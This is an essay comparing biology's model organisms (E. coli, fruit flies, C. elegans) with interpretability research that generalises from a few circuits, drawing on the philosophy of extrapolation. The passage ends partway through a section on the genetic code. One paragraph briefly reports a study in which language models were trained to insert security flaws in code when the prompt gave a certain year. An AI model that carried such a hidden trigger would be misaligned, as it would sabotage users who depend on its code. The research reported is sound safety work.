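# The model-organism strategy in biology as a precedent for interpretability built on exemplary circuits

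## Model organisms, circuits and the problem of the convenient case

A model organism is a species that biologists study intensively, using shared tools and stocks, so that they can apply what they find to other species. Familiar examples are the fruit fly, the laboratory mouse and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Much of what biologists learned in the twentieth century about heredity, the genetic code and how embryos develop came from a few such species, out of some nine million on Earth.

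Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside trained neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. Its researchers have followed a similar strategy. They have analyzed a few small mechanisms, called circuits, in detail in a few networks, and they often draw conclusions from these about networks in general.

Both fields work mostly on cases that are easy to study, and those cases may not be typical. A species that breeds quickly in a bottle may be unusual among animals for that very reason, and the same may be true of a mechanism that a person can recognise inside a network. Biologists have worried about this problem in their own field for decades. Alfred and Baldwin (2015), in *New opportunities at the wild frontier*, asked how well the standard model organisms represent the rest of life, and observed that some do not even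 represent their own species very well.

### What makes a species a model organism

Any species that scientists experiment on is an experimental organism. Model organisms are a subset, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) includes any organism used to draw conclusions about some other target, and grades the cases from minimal to complex. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), define the term more strictly. On their account, researchers use a model organism to study many different phenomena, expect the results to hold for many other species, and support the work with standard strains, stock centres and databases. Biologists study red-eared terrapins to learn how a turtle's shell develops, but the results may apply only to turtles. Dogs are valuable for research on behaviour and disease, although their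 large genomes and long generations make them awkward for genetics. Neither species is a model organism in the stricter sense. That sense is more useful here because it picks out the species from which biologists generalise most boldly.

Breeders standardise a laboratory strain by removing most of its natural variation, so that two laboratories can experiment on nearly identical organisms. The strain can become very different from its wild relatives. According to *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12*, microbiologists isolated the bacterial strain K-12 in 1922 from a patient recovering from diphtheria. After decades of storage and deliberate mutation, for example, it has lost several surface structures and can no longer establish itself in the human gut.

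The term "model organism" came into wide use in the 1990s, with the projects to sequence whole genomes. In 2000 (1999 according to Ankeny and Leonelli), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, made the term official with a list of model organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list originally consisted of the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a social amoeba and budding yeast. The NIH added the plant *Arabidopsis* a year later, and by 2007 it had added the chicken, the water flea, fission yeast and the mould *Neurospora*. An archived copy of the NIH's *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research* from January 2009 lists the same thirteen.

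The NIH list omits *E. coli*, although a 1990 government report had put it among the core species of the Human Genome Project. Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, calls it the most important model organism in biology. The list is therefore a record of what one medical funder chose to support, and a poor guide to which species biologists have learned most from.

### Why these species were convenient

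According to Blount, *E. coli* was among the most widely available choices when researchers in the early twentieth century were looking for something to work on. Teaching laboratories already kept it because it has hardy, harmless strains that grow quickly on many foods and that microbiologists can isolate from virtually anyone.

Thomas Hunt Morgan took up the fruit fly because he wanted an animal that was cheaper than mice and would fit into a very small laboratory, according to *Drosophila melanogaster: How and Why It Became a Model Organism* (2025). *Developmental genetics with model organisms* (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022) describes how the flies lived in half-pint milk bottles, fed on bananas and produced a new generation every 10 to 14 days.

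*C. elegans* was a more deliberate choice. In a 1963 funding proposal, Sydney Brenner asked for an animal that had a short life cycle, was small enough to handle in bulk like a microbe, and had few enough cells for researchers to trace them all. The worm is a millimetre long, completes its life cycle in three to four days, and has only about 300 neurons. Every individual has the same cells. Luck still played a part. Brenner also needed a species whose nerve cells showed up clearly under the electron microscope, and *The beginning of connectomics* recounts that the first attempt with *C. elegans* failed because the specimen was a dauer larva, a survival form with an impenetrable skin. Brenner asked for another try, this time with an adult, and the picture was clear.

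Laboratory mice came from hobbyists, who had bred them for coat colour long before geneticists wanted them. *Mouse Genome Informatics (MGI)* traces many of today's inbred strains to the stocks of one breeder, Abby Lathrop, who sold mice both as pets and to scientists. C. C. Little began the first inbred strain in 1909 to pursue the idea that cancer is hereditary. Mice have the great advantage of being mammals, but they are much less convenient for genetics than flies because they have small litters, take up a lot of room, and carry their embryos out of sight.

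Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard recall that when the systematic searches for mutants in the fly and the worm began in the 1970s, almost nobody thought of these species as models for "higher" organisms. Vertebrates and invertebrates looked so different that a shared genetic control of development seemed highly unlikely, and its discovery came as a great surprise. The recollection carries weight because Nüsslein-Volhard ran some of those searches. The eventual success of the fly and the worm is therefore no evidence that biologists knew in advance which species would yield findings that generalised.

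### Scope and target, exemplar and surrogate

Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish two things that a claim based on a model organism has to specify. The *representational target* is the phenomenon the finding is about, and the *representational scope* is the range of other organisms researchers mean to apply it to.

Programmed cell death shows the difference between target and scope. As a *C. elegans* hermaphrodite develops, exactly 131 of its cells die on schedule, and geneticists used mutant worms to identify many of the genes that carry out the process. The target is programmed cell death, but that doesn't settle the scope. Athéa and Heck (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* that the results might apply only to other *C. elegans*, or also to other worms, to insects or to mammals. The scope proved very wide, because biologists later found corresponding genes in humans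 and the basic features of the process in plants and animals.

Findings from one species can differ in how widely they apply. In the same worm, sex depends on the ratio of X chromosomes to other chromosomes, whereas in mammals it depends on a gene on the Y chromosome. Athéa and Heck conclude that biologists can estimate a finding's scope better by comparing several organisms afterwards than by predicting it beforehand from how closely two species are related.

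In *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* (2009), the biologist Jessica Bolker draws another distinction, based on what a model is for. An *exemplar* represents a larger group to which it belongs, as the zebrafish does for vertebrates in the study of embryos. A *surrogate* substitutes for one specific target that researchers cannot easily study, as a mouse does for a human patient, though rodents also serve as exemplars.

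Exemplars and surrogates call for different tests. An exemplar has to be typical of its group, while a surrogate has to match its target only in the process under study, including how that process responds to a treatment. A mouse that carries the human mutation for Huntington's disease could therefore be a good surrogate even if it were very atypical of mammals. Athéa and Heck also note that an exemplar shows the phenomenon naturally, whereas experimenters usually have to induce a disease in a surrogate.

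Ankeny and Leonelli object that the division does not fit model organisms cleanly, because the same species often serves as both, and does so for many species besides humans. Their objection is a good reason to apply the labels to particular uses of a species. The labels are still needed, because a mouse that has passed one test may fail the other.

### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes on a number, its activation, that depends on the total. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes the resulting procedure down, so anyone who wants to know it has to look for it after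 training. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as an edge at a certain angle or a name that has already occurred. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often the representation is spread over many neurons. The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

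Most language models also contain *attention heads*. The network processes each token at its own position in the text, and attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head scores every token up to that point and copies information mainly from the tokens that score highest. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

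A *circuit* is a set of connected parts inside a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test whether a part belongs to a circuit by *ablation*, which means switching the part off, for instance by replacing its output with zero or with its average value, and seeing what stops working. Geneticists similarly use knockouts, animals that lack one gene. Both methods can mislead. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard report that removing some supposedly important genes from mice had no significant effect, possibly because related genes made up for the loss. In GPT-2 small, when researchers ablate the attention heads that normally perform a task, certain other heads take over part of it.

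Three circuits come up again and again in the literature.

*Curve detectors* are neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Each responds to curved edges that have a radius of about 60 pixels and face a particular direction. Olah and colleagues (2020) traced in *Zoom In* how the network builds them from simpler detectors in earlier layers. These simpler detectors raise a curve detector's activation when their orientation fits the curve and lower it when their orientation conflicts.

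Induction heads continue repeated sequences in language models. If an unusual surname followed "Professor" early in a text, an induction head finds that earlier occurrence when "Professor" appears again and raises the probability of the same surname. The circuit needs at least two attention heads in different layers, because an earlier head must first record at each token which token came before it. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2021 and 2022.

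The *indirect-object circuit* in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped it in 2022 and found 26 attention heads with distinct functions. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

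*Zoom In* also contains the hypothesis on which generalisation from such cases depends. It makes three claims, which it labels speculative: features are the fundamental units of networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand, and analogous features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The last claim is the *universality* hypothesis. The essay introduces the three with an early version of cell theory, which Theodor Schwann set out in three claims in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have survived, but the third, that new cells form spontaneously like crystals, was wrong.

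A careful description of a curve detector in InceptionV1 applies only to that network unless universality holds, in which case the detector is an exemplar in Bolker's sense and the description also applies to image networks in general.

### Who has compared networks with organisms

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, developed the biological comparison in an essay, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He likens training to an alien form of evolution, and people who look inside networks to the first anatomists, who described structures before they had principles to organise them. In his analogy, large specialised parts of a network correspond to brain regions or organs, and distinctive patterns of weights in the later layers correspond to tissues. Comparing the structures of several networks would be a form of comparative anatomy.

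One of the more exact parallels is with gene regulation. Geneticists draw it as a graph in which genes excite and inhibit one another, and they simplify the graph by looking for small recurring patterns, called motifs. Olah reports that motifs also occur in image networks, and that one of them simplifies some early vision circuits by as much as fifty times. But the standard methods for finding motifs do not carry over directly, because they rely on each gene connecting to few others, and most neurons connect to very many.

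Olah compares universality to convergent evolution, in which similar traits arise independently, as echolocation did in bats and dolphins. But Olah sees a weakness in the comparison, because the well-known cases of convergence concern abilities, whereas universality concerns internal parts. It is not very surprising that two networks trained on the same task acquire the same ability. A closer parallel for a shared feature would be two lineages arriving at the same chemical, and for a shared circuit, the same mutation arising several times. Examples such as echolocation lend little support to this much stronger expectation.

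Olah calls the essay speculative, leaves open whether its claims would hold up under more thought, and writes about evolution as a layperson, so the essay is best read as a source of hypotheses. It compares networks with organisms in general and does not discuss what biologists learned from relying on a few organisms.

In AI safety research, "model organism" usually means a network that researchers have trained to show a known fault so that they can study it. In a well-known example from 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Such a network is like a disease model in biology, such as the mouse with the Huntington's mutation, and serves as a surrogate. Some safety researchers have proposed the name *trait model* instead, which avoids the confusion. Google's Gemma language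 models are much closer to what biologists mean by a model organism. They were trained in the ordinary way, anyone can download their weights, and Google has released a shared set of interpretability tools for them.

Psychologists and neuroscientists also use networks as stand-ins for animals and people. Hardalupas, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that such networks offer no principled basis for extending results to any definite class of organisms. They are more like the squid, which physiologists chose for its giant nerve fibre and not because it resembled other animals. This objection concerns inferences from networks to brains. Inferences from one network to another need a separate defence, because networks can share a design, training data and a training method.

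### Other networks, and the rest of the same network

A finding about a circuit can fail to generalise in two ways. Other networks may do the same job differently. Or every network may contain the circuit, but it may still be a poor guide to the networks' other computations. Even if all image networks had curve detectors, for example, the mechanism they use to distinguish a terrier from a spaniel might be much harder to understand.

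Biologists face both difficulties, though they have written more about differences between species. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard touch on the other difficulty when they remark that genes whose mutation has a clean, distinct effect are the exception. A geneticist who generalises from such genes is relying on unusual cases, even within one species. The indirect-object circuit may be unusual in the same way. Its task has one correct answer, a computer can generate thousands of test sentences from a template, and the score is easy to calculate. Most of what a language model does with ordinary prose has none of these advantages.

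The two possibilities also need different evidence. To find out whether other networks share a circuit, researchers can train or download more networks and search them for it. To find out whether a circuit is typical of its own network, they would need a fair sample of that network's computations, including the ones nobody has described yet. Evidence for universality does not provide such a sample, because researchers can only search other networks for circuits they have already found, and those may be the easy ones.

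## Philosophical arguments about what licenses an inference from one organism to others

Researchers who rely on the universality hypothesis extend findings from a few networks to networks that nobody has looked inside. Biologists do something similar when they apply a finding about flies to cats, and philosophers of biology disagree about what justifies it. Much of their debate concerns whether a fly is a "model" in the same sense as a set of equations, and each answer implies something different about what a biologist should check before generalising.

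### Specimens and equations

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, begin with a famous pair of equations. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic almost ceased, and predatory fish became more common relative to their prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this by writing V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, and assuming that

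dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is the efficiency with which predators turn food into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Over a cycle, the average number of prey is m/(ab), and the average number of predators is r/a. Fishing removes both at rate f, so r becomes r − f and m becomes m + f. This raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. When fishing stops, the average number of predators rises again and the average number of prey falls.

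Volterra knew which assumptions produced this result because he had chosen them. To apply the result to real fish, he had to judge whether the fish met those assumptions well enough. Geneticists took the fruit fly from the wild rather than building it from chosen assumptions. They have altered it a good deal since, but they still treat it as a specimen, meaning a sample from a wider class of organisms.

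The fly is an animal but not necessarily a typical one, so generalising from it to other animals needs some further justification. Levy and Currie describe three ways to provide it. The most obvious is to check the other species directly. A geneticist who has found a DNA sequence in one species can search for it in another and test whether it has the same function there. Levy and Currie do not count this as using the first organism as a stand-in, because the evidence comes from the second species and the original work served only as a guide to what to look for. Researchers take this route when they search a second image network for curve detectors.

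The other two routes do involve an inference. One relies on what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence. Biologists already know that a range of organisms are alike in some broad respect, so they conclude that a more specific finding from one probably holds for the rest. The other route relies on shared ancestry.

### The squid axon

Levy and Currie's example of circumstantial evidence is the nerve impulse. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied it in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre so large that they could control the voltage across its membrane and measure the resulting currents. They found that a rise in voltage makes the membrane more permeable to sodium, which flows in and raises the voltage further. Sodium permeability then falls, potassium permeability rises, and potassium flows out until the voltage returns to its resting level. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) described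 these changes with equations that predicted the shape, size and speed of the impulse fairly accurately, although they had fitted the equations only to currents measured at controlled voltages.

Hodgkin and Huxley also had a reason to think the mechanism was more general. Changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and the hearts of mammals. Levy and Currie quote the conclusion that the basic mechanism may be the same in all of them. In the rest of that sentence, Hodgkin and Huxley warn that impulses differ greatly in shape between tissues, so "some at least of the parameters must have very different values". On the previous page, they say that the equations as they stand apply "only to the isolated squid giant axon".

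Later work supported the warning. A nerve impulse lets sodium into the cell, which then uses energy to pump it out. In the squid, the inward sodium current and the outward potassium current overlap and partly cancel, so much more sodium enters than the impulse needs. Neuroscientists long supposed from this that nerve impulses in general were wasteful, until measurements in several mammalian neurons showed otherwise. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010) compared computer simulations of seven kinds of neuron. The squid axon was the outlier, taking in about eleven times the minimum amount of sodium at 6.3°C, while a relay neuron from the mouse brain took in almost exactly the minimum. Temperature explains part of the gap, because the squid's figure falls to about four times the minimum at 18°C.

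The potassium half of the mechanism varies too. Many mammalian axons have an insulating sheath of myelin, with gaps called nodes where the impulse renews itself. Recordings from these axons show a "conspicuous absence" of the voltage-controlled potassium currents that are so important in the squid, according to *Two-pore domain potassium channels enable action potential generation*. In *The mechanosensitive ion channel TRAAK is localized to the mammalian node*, a drug that blocks voltage-controlled potassium channels had no effect on the nodes of rats, which contain a different potassium channel, TRAAK. A 2025 review, *Potassium channel clustering*, lists both types of channel at mammalian nodes, but the voltage-controlled type clearly contributes differently to the impulse there than it does in the squid.

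The squid finding generalised best at about the level of detail that the evidence for generalising it supported. Hodgkin and Huxley knew that many tissues depended on sodium and potassium in similar ways, and this similarity broadly held up. They had no comparable evidence about the overlap of the currents, and on that point the squid was misleading. The same caution applies to circuits. If many language models continue repeated sequences, we can reasonably expect them to contain some copying mechanism, but this doesn't show that the mechanism uses the same number of attention heads or the same layers in each model.

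The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists usually do not generalise from organisms picked for an extreme feature, such as the squid's giant axon. They did generalise from the squid, within limits, because they had independent evidence from other species.

### Inference from shared ancestry

Biologists call a trait shared by two species homologous, as opposed to convergent, if both inherited it from a common ancestor. Levy and Currie illustrate inference from homology with the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives so deep that biologists have not been able to measure the metabolism of a live one. In 2010 Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from smaller squid of the same family. The reasoning is that if several members of a family share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, so a member that nobody has measured probably has it too. Rosa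 and Seibel concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in the same seas, and that it probably floats and ambushes its prey.

Levy and Currie argue that geneticists reason in the same way when they extend findings from the fruit fly to all species that reproduce sexually. Organisms copy their hereditary machinery very accurately from one generation to the next, so traits tend to persist. The more basic the trait, the less likely it is to have changed. Biologists therefore have a reason to expect species to be similar even in traits they have never compared.

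Relatedness is a rough guide, though. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) compares cancer tests in rats, mice and hamsters, and finds that a chemical that causes cancer in one of these species causes it in a second about 75% of the time. How strongly this supports the inference depends on how many chemicals cause cancer in the second species anyway. But the inference still fails about a quarter of the time, even though these rodents are much more like one another than like humans.

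Laboratory species may also be unusual members of their own groups. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, point out that *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are highly specialised, and that their genes have often diverged far from the corresponding genes in mammals. Levy and Currie accept that choosing convenient species biases the sample and so narrows the class to which findings apply. They also see a serious difficulty for bacteria, which pass genes directly between lineages. A gene in *E. coli* may have a different history from the gene next to it, leaving it unclear which relatives should share it.

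### Practices, keys and carriers

Ankeny and Leonelli think that a focus on ancestry leaves out most of what researchers do. A community that works on one species maintains stock centres, databases and standard strains, and expects its members to share data quickly. In later work, Ankeny and Leonelli call these arrangements a repertoire, and think they partly enable a species to represent others. They also observe that claims about how widely findings apply often begin as promises to be justified later, because several of the standard organisms were in use before anyone knew how similar the genes of different species were.

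A database plausibly makes it easier to check how representative a worm is, though it is not obvious how it could make the worm more representative, since it doesn't change the worm. When geneticists have recorded the genes of worms and mice in compatible ways, they can compare them easily and find mismatches sooner. But good organisation is not evidence of similarity, and a large, efficient community could spend decades studying a species that turned out to be unusual.

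Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, agrees with Ankeny and Leonelli that organisms represent other organisms, but argues that background knowledge cannot justify an inference until someone has specified what the inference is. Sartori compares this with a treasure map, where knowing from the legend that a cross means treasure is separate from knowing whether any treasure is there. A claim based on a model organism likewise needs a *key*, a rule that converts a property of the organism into the property that researchers attribute to the target. The key can be as simple as scaling a drug dose by body weight. Biologists often leave it unstated. In a 2021 study of anaesthetics in *C. elegans*, for example, researchers took their results to be relevant to humans but gave little detail on how a worm's behaviour corresponds to a person's.

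Sartori gives the example of how DNA folds inside the cell. In vertebrates, a protein called CTCF is the main cause of the boundaries between folded regions. Flies have a version of CTCF, but it is present at only 28% of their boundaries, and other proteins probably matter more. A biologist studying flies could defensibly infer that some set of proteins does the corresponding job in humans, but would be wrong to infer that they are the same proteins. Identifying the human proteins requires evidence about humans. Sartori concludes that each such inference needs its own justification, and that a species' past accuracy as a model does not make it accurate in general.

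Claims about circuits are ambiguous in the same way. "Other language models have induction heads" could mean that they contain the same two-step circuit, or only that some of their heads continue repeated sequences. Evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one.

Sartori also disputes the contrast between specimens and equations. Volterra needed background assumptions to apply his equations to real fish, just as geneticists need assumptions about ancestry, and a large climate model can be about as hard to understand as an organism. Whether a fly is a typical specimen also depends on which property and which class the biologist has in mind. These points show that the difference is one of degree. But ancestry is still an unusually strong assumption, because the theory of evolution supports it independently and it covers thousands of traits at once.

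Marcel Weber, another philosopher of biology, puts less weight on representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber sees organisms as instruments for causal inference. Standardised strains let experimenters change one factor, observe the effect, and so identify causes that they could not isolate in the wild. Weber also stresses that work on one organism produces techniques for work on others. Levy and Currie give the example of a system for switching on chosen genes in chosen tissues, which geneticists developed in flies and later used in frogs, zebrafish and mice. A technique can spread even when the findings don't, as with ablation, which works on almost any network, whether or not the network contains the circuit that researchers first used it to study.

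This explains how biologists obtain reliable knowledge of the fly, but not how far that knowledge extends to other organisms. The Encyclopedia raises the same question about accounts that don't rely on representation.

In *Representing with model organisms*, Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda propose a compromise in which organisms are *carriers* of models. They compare an organism to a hydraulic computer from the 1950s that used water moving between tanks to represent money moving through an economy. The model included only the parts that someone had interpreted as representing something, so it excluded the pump, even though the machine needed it.

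Their biological example is a model of flower development that came from research on *Arabidopsis* and the snapdragon. In the model, three gene activities, A, B and C, act in four rings of tissue. A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels. Botanists apply this model to other plants and leave out nearly everything else about *Arabidopsis*. So the model represents flower development in other species, and the plant as a whole doesn't represent anything.

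The idea of a carrier suits networks well. Researchers who study GPT-2 small hope to transfer a diagram of some of its attention heads, with an interpretation of what each one does, to much larger language models. They don't expect GPT-2 small as a whole to resemble those models. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda leave open how to justify such a transfer, although they agree with Levy and Currie that relatedness is crucial when biologists decide which organism to study.

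### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the most direct treatment of justification in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel first considers simple induction, the policy of assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott notes that this policy, oddly, gives the most freedom to generalise to people who know little about either organism, because they will know of few differences between the two.

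Requiring evidence that the two organisms are alike in the relevant way leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study rats because they cannot run the experiment on humans. To know that rats are a good guide, they would have to know that the same causes operate in humans, and if they knew that, they would not need the rats. Some critics of animal research conclude that animal experiments can only suggest hypotheses.

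Steel's proposed solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the animal, then compare the animal with humans only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. They can compare even fewer steps if any difference at the earlier steps would have to show up at a later one, because a match at the later step is then evidence that the earlier steps match too.

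Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on food such as grain and nuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, but experiments on mice found no such effect. People who consume more of it get liver cancer more often, but that correlation could have another explanation, and testing it on people would be unethical. The question was therefore whether humans respond to aflatoxin more like rats or mice.

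Toxicologists compared how aflatoxin acts in rats, mice and humans, stage by stage. In the first stage, enzymes convert aflatoxin into other compounds, similarly in all three species but faster in mice. In the second, other enzymes make these products harmless, which mice do far better than rats or humans. In rat livers, the remaining product binds to DNA at guanine, one of the four DNA bases, and forms a complex called an adduct. Cells with these adducts have unusually many mutations in which a guanine–cytosine pair becomes an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found such mutations in living rats and in cultured cells, including human ones. Rats given aflatoxin also had these mutations in active cancer-causing genes, while untreated rats did not.

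The comparison favours the rat, even though no one has observed the whole process in a human. According to Trott, human cells also formed more adducts than rat cells, so the risk in rats may be a lower bound for the risk in humans. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in a living animal, which could account for the difference. The contrast with mice is not absolute, because aflatoxin can cause cancer in infant mice.

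Steel's method weakens the circle but does not remove it. Researchers have to know where differences are likely, which they learn from earlier comparisons of other species and other poisons, and they could miss a step nobody had thought of. Still, the method makes good use of partial knowledge of the target, which is often available when full knowledge is not. *Models and mechanisms* defends comparative process tracing on the grounds that an account of extrapolation has to work even when the species differ in relevant ways and information about the target is limited. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares the method with three other strategies, including reasoning from ancestry, and concludes that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. By that criterion, ancestry alone is one of the weaker grounds for extrapolation.

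Interpretability researchers are in a better position than toxicologists because they can experiment directly on a target network if they have its weights. The circle is still a problem when the weights are secret, the network does not exist yet, or it is too large to analyse in practice. Process tracing could help in the last case. For example, a researcher who expected a large language model to have the usual induction circuit could check one doubtful link, such as whether an earlier head records the previous token.

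Steel's shortcut of checking a late step works badly for neural networks, because training pushes them towards the same outputs however they compute them. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so matching outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the comparison has to include intermediate steps.

### Without common descent

Levy and Currie call the method that relies on ancestry "unique to biology (or near enough)". Two networks that started from different random weights share no ancestor from which to inherit a circuit, so if both contain curve detectors, the resemblance is convergent.

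Convergence can also support an inference, as it does in the argument about the colossal squid. Rosa and Seibel estimated how much the squid eats and compared the figure with the needs of fast-chasing predators from other lineages. High-speed hunting takes a lot of energy whatever an animal's ancestry, so an animal that eats so little probably doesn't hunt that way. This reasoning requires knowledge of the pressure, and it applies only to traits that the pressure affects. Shared ancestry can also support confident inferences about arbitrary details, which similar pressures would not. For example, nearly all living things use the same code to translate genes into proteins, though other codes would presumably work. A biologist can count on finding that code in a newly discovered beetle because beetles inherited it.

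Levy and Currie explain inference from shared ancestry as reasoning from a common cause. Separately trained networks can have other kinds of common cause, such as the same training data, architecture (the design of the layers and their connections) and objective (the quantity that training optimizes).

Two networks trained on the same data can learn the same regularities. Photographs contain many curved edges, so it is reasonable to expect any good image network to represent curves somehow. The expectation is weaker for rare regularities, which one network may learn and another miss. The data alone also do not show how many steps a network takes to compute a feature or how many neurons it uses to represent it.

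A shared architecture limits which mechanisms are possible. The induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so no network with a single layer can contain it, and researchers can know this without an experiment. That is firmer than most generalisations in biology. But it only excludes mechanisms, and several may remain. A shared architecture does not even put corresponding parts in corresponding places. Suppose a layer has incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂, and each of its neurons applies the same function σ. For an input x, the layer contributes W₂σ(W₁x). If P is a matrix that puts the neurons in a different order, and Pᵀ is the matrix that restores the original order, then

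W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

Reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights doesn't change what the network does. A layer of n neurons can be arranged in n! ways, more than three million for a layer of ten. Neuron 7 in one network therefore has no special connection to neuron 7 in another, so researchers need what Sartori calls a key and have to match neurons by what they do.

Training models on the same objective rewards the same outputs, which justifies expecting them to behave similarly, at least on inputs like the training examples. If only one mechanism could produce that behaviour, the models would share that mechanism too. If several could, the one each model learns may depend on its random starting weights.

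Two models that have the same design but different random seeds share their data, architecture and objective, and differ only by chance. If the models differ in some feature, these shared causes do not determine it, so they cannot justify generalising about it from one model to others.

Some networks do have ancestors, because developers often make a new network by fine-tuning a trained one, which means continuing its training on new examples. The descendant begins as an exact copy, so its neuron 7 corresponds to its ancestor's neuron 7, and two networks fine-tuned from the same original share by descent whatever fine-tuning left unchanged in both. Levy and Currie's reasoning applies to such networks almost literally. Researchers may even have an advantage over biologists, because the ancestor often still exists as a file that they can compare with its descendants weight by weight. They would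 still have to test the circuit in the descendant, since small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour.

Distillation trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. A student that starts from random weights acquires the teacher's behaviour without inheriting any of its parts, and may produce the same answers in a different way. The teacher's outputs are then another shared cause, like training data, and support the same limited conclusions. If developers instead build the student from some of the teacher's layers, it inherits structure too.

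Lineages can also mix. Developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned networks, or train one network on the outputs of several others, which makes descent as hard to trace as it is in bacteria that exchange genes. When a company does not disclose how it made a network, outsiders may not know whether it is related to one they have already studied.

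## Which findings from bacteria, flies and worms held elsewhere

Biologists have extended findings from a few species to the rest of life for about a century, so we can now compare the philosophers' arguments with the results. In 1954 Jacques Monod, who studied the genes of *E. coli* at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, went as far as saying that anything found to be true of *E. coli* must also be true of elephants.

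### The elephant saying

The remark probably goes back to the Dutch microbiologist Albert Kluyver, who wrote in 1926: "From elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same". Kluyver was talking about how cells obtain energy, and his claim has held up very well. *The unseen world* explains that he had recognised two common patterns. All kinds of respiration, including those that use no oxygen, pass electrons from one chemical to another, and both respiration and fermentation drive growth by attaching phosphate groups to molecules. Yeast and animal muscle, for example, break down sugar through nearly the same series of molecules (Kornberg 1987).

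Monod's version has no such limit. He and his colleague François Jacob later repeated it as an "old axiom", without mentioning Kluyver, and it appealed to people who wanted biology to be simple. In *Asking a question*, a microbiologist recalls falling for the phrase's "elegant reductionism" as a student. Embryologists tended to be less impressed, because they studied the differences between species and thought it risky to generalise from one embryo to another. Monod himself had been more careful in 1947, when he suggested that the way microbes switch on enzymes might help to explain how an embryo's cells become different, but thought there was too little evidence from embryos to conclude that the mechanism was the same.

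Falk (2009) reversed Monod's saying by calling one part of a history of genetics *What is true for E. coli is not true for the elephant*, and Leake, in *Emerging Biophysics Techniques*, objects that findings from *E. coli* are only sometimes true of other bacteria. Taken literally, the saying is false, since an elephant's cells have a nucleus and a bacterium has none. It makes more sense as a policy of assuming that a bacterial finding applies to animals until somebody shows otherwise. Whether that is a good policy depends on how particular findings turned out.

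### The genetic code

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and reads the copy three bases at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, stands for one of the 20 standard amino acids or marks the end of the protein. The genetic code is the table that lists what each of the 64 codons means.

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found the first entry in the table of the genetic code. They added RNA containing only the base U to an extract of broken *E. coli* cells, and the extract produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. From 1964 Nirenberg's group used pieces of RNA three bases long. Such a piece makes a ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, bind the matching transfer RNA and the amino acid it carries. The group caught the ribosomes on a filter and used a radioactive label to identify the amino acid. Making all 64 pieces and testing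 each against the 20 amino acids took about a year.

Nirenberg (2004) recalls in *Deciphering the genetic code* that his group deciphered the code before asking whether it was universal. In 1967 Richard Marshall, Thomas Caskey and Nirenberg repeated the binding test with transfer RNA from the toad *Xenopus* and from guinea pig liver (Nirenberg's memoir says hamster). The results for the bacterium, toad and guinea pig agreed almost completely.

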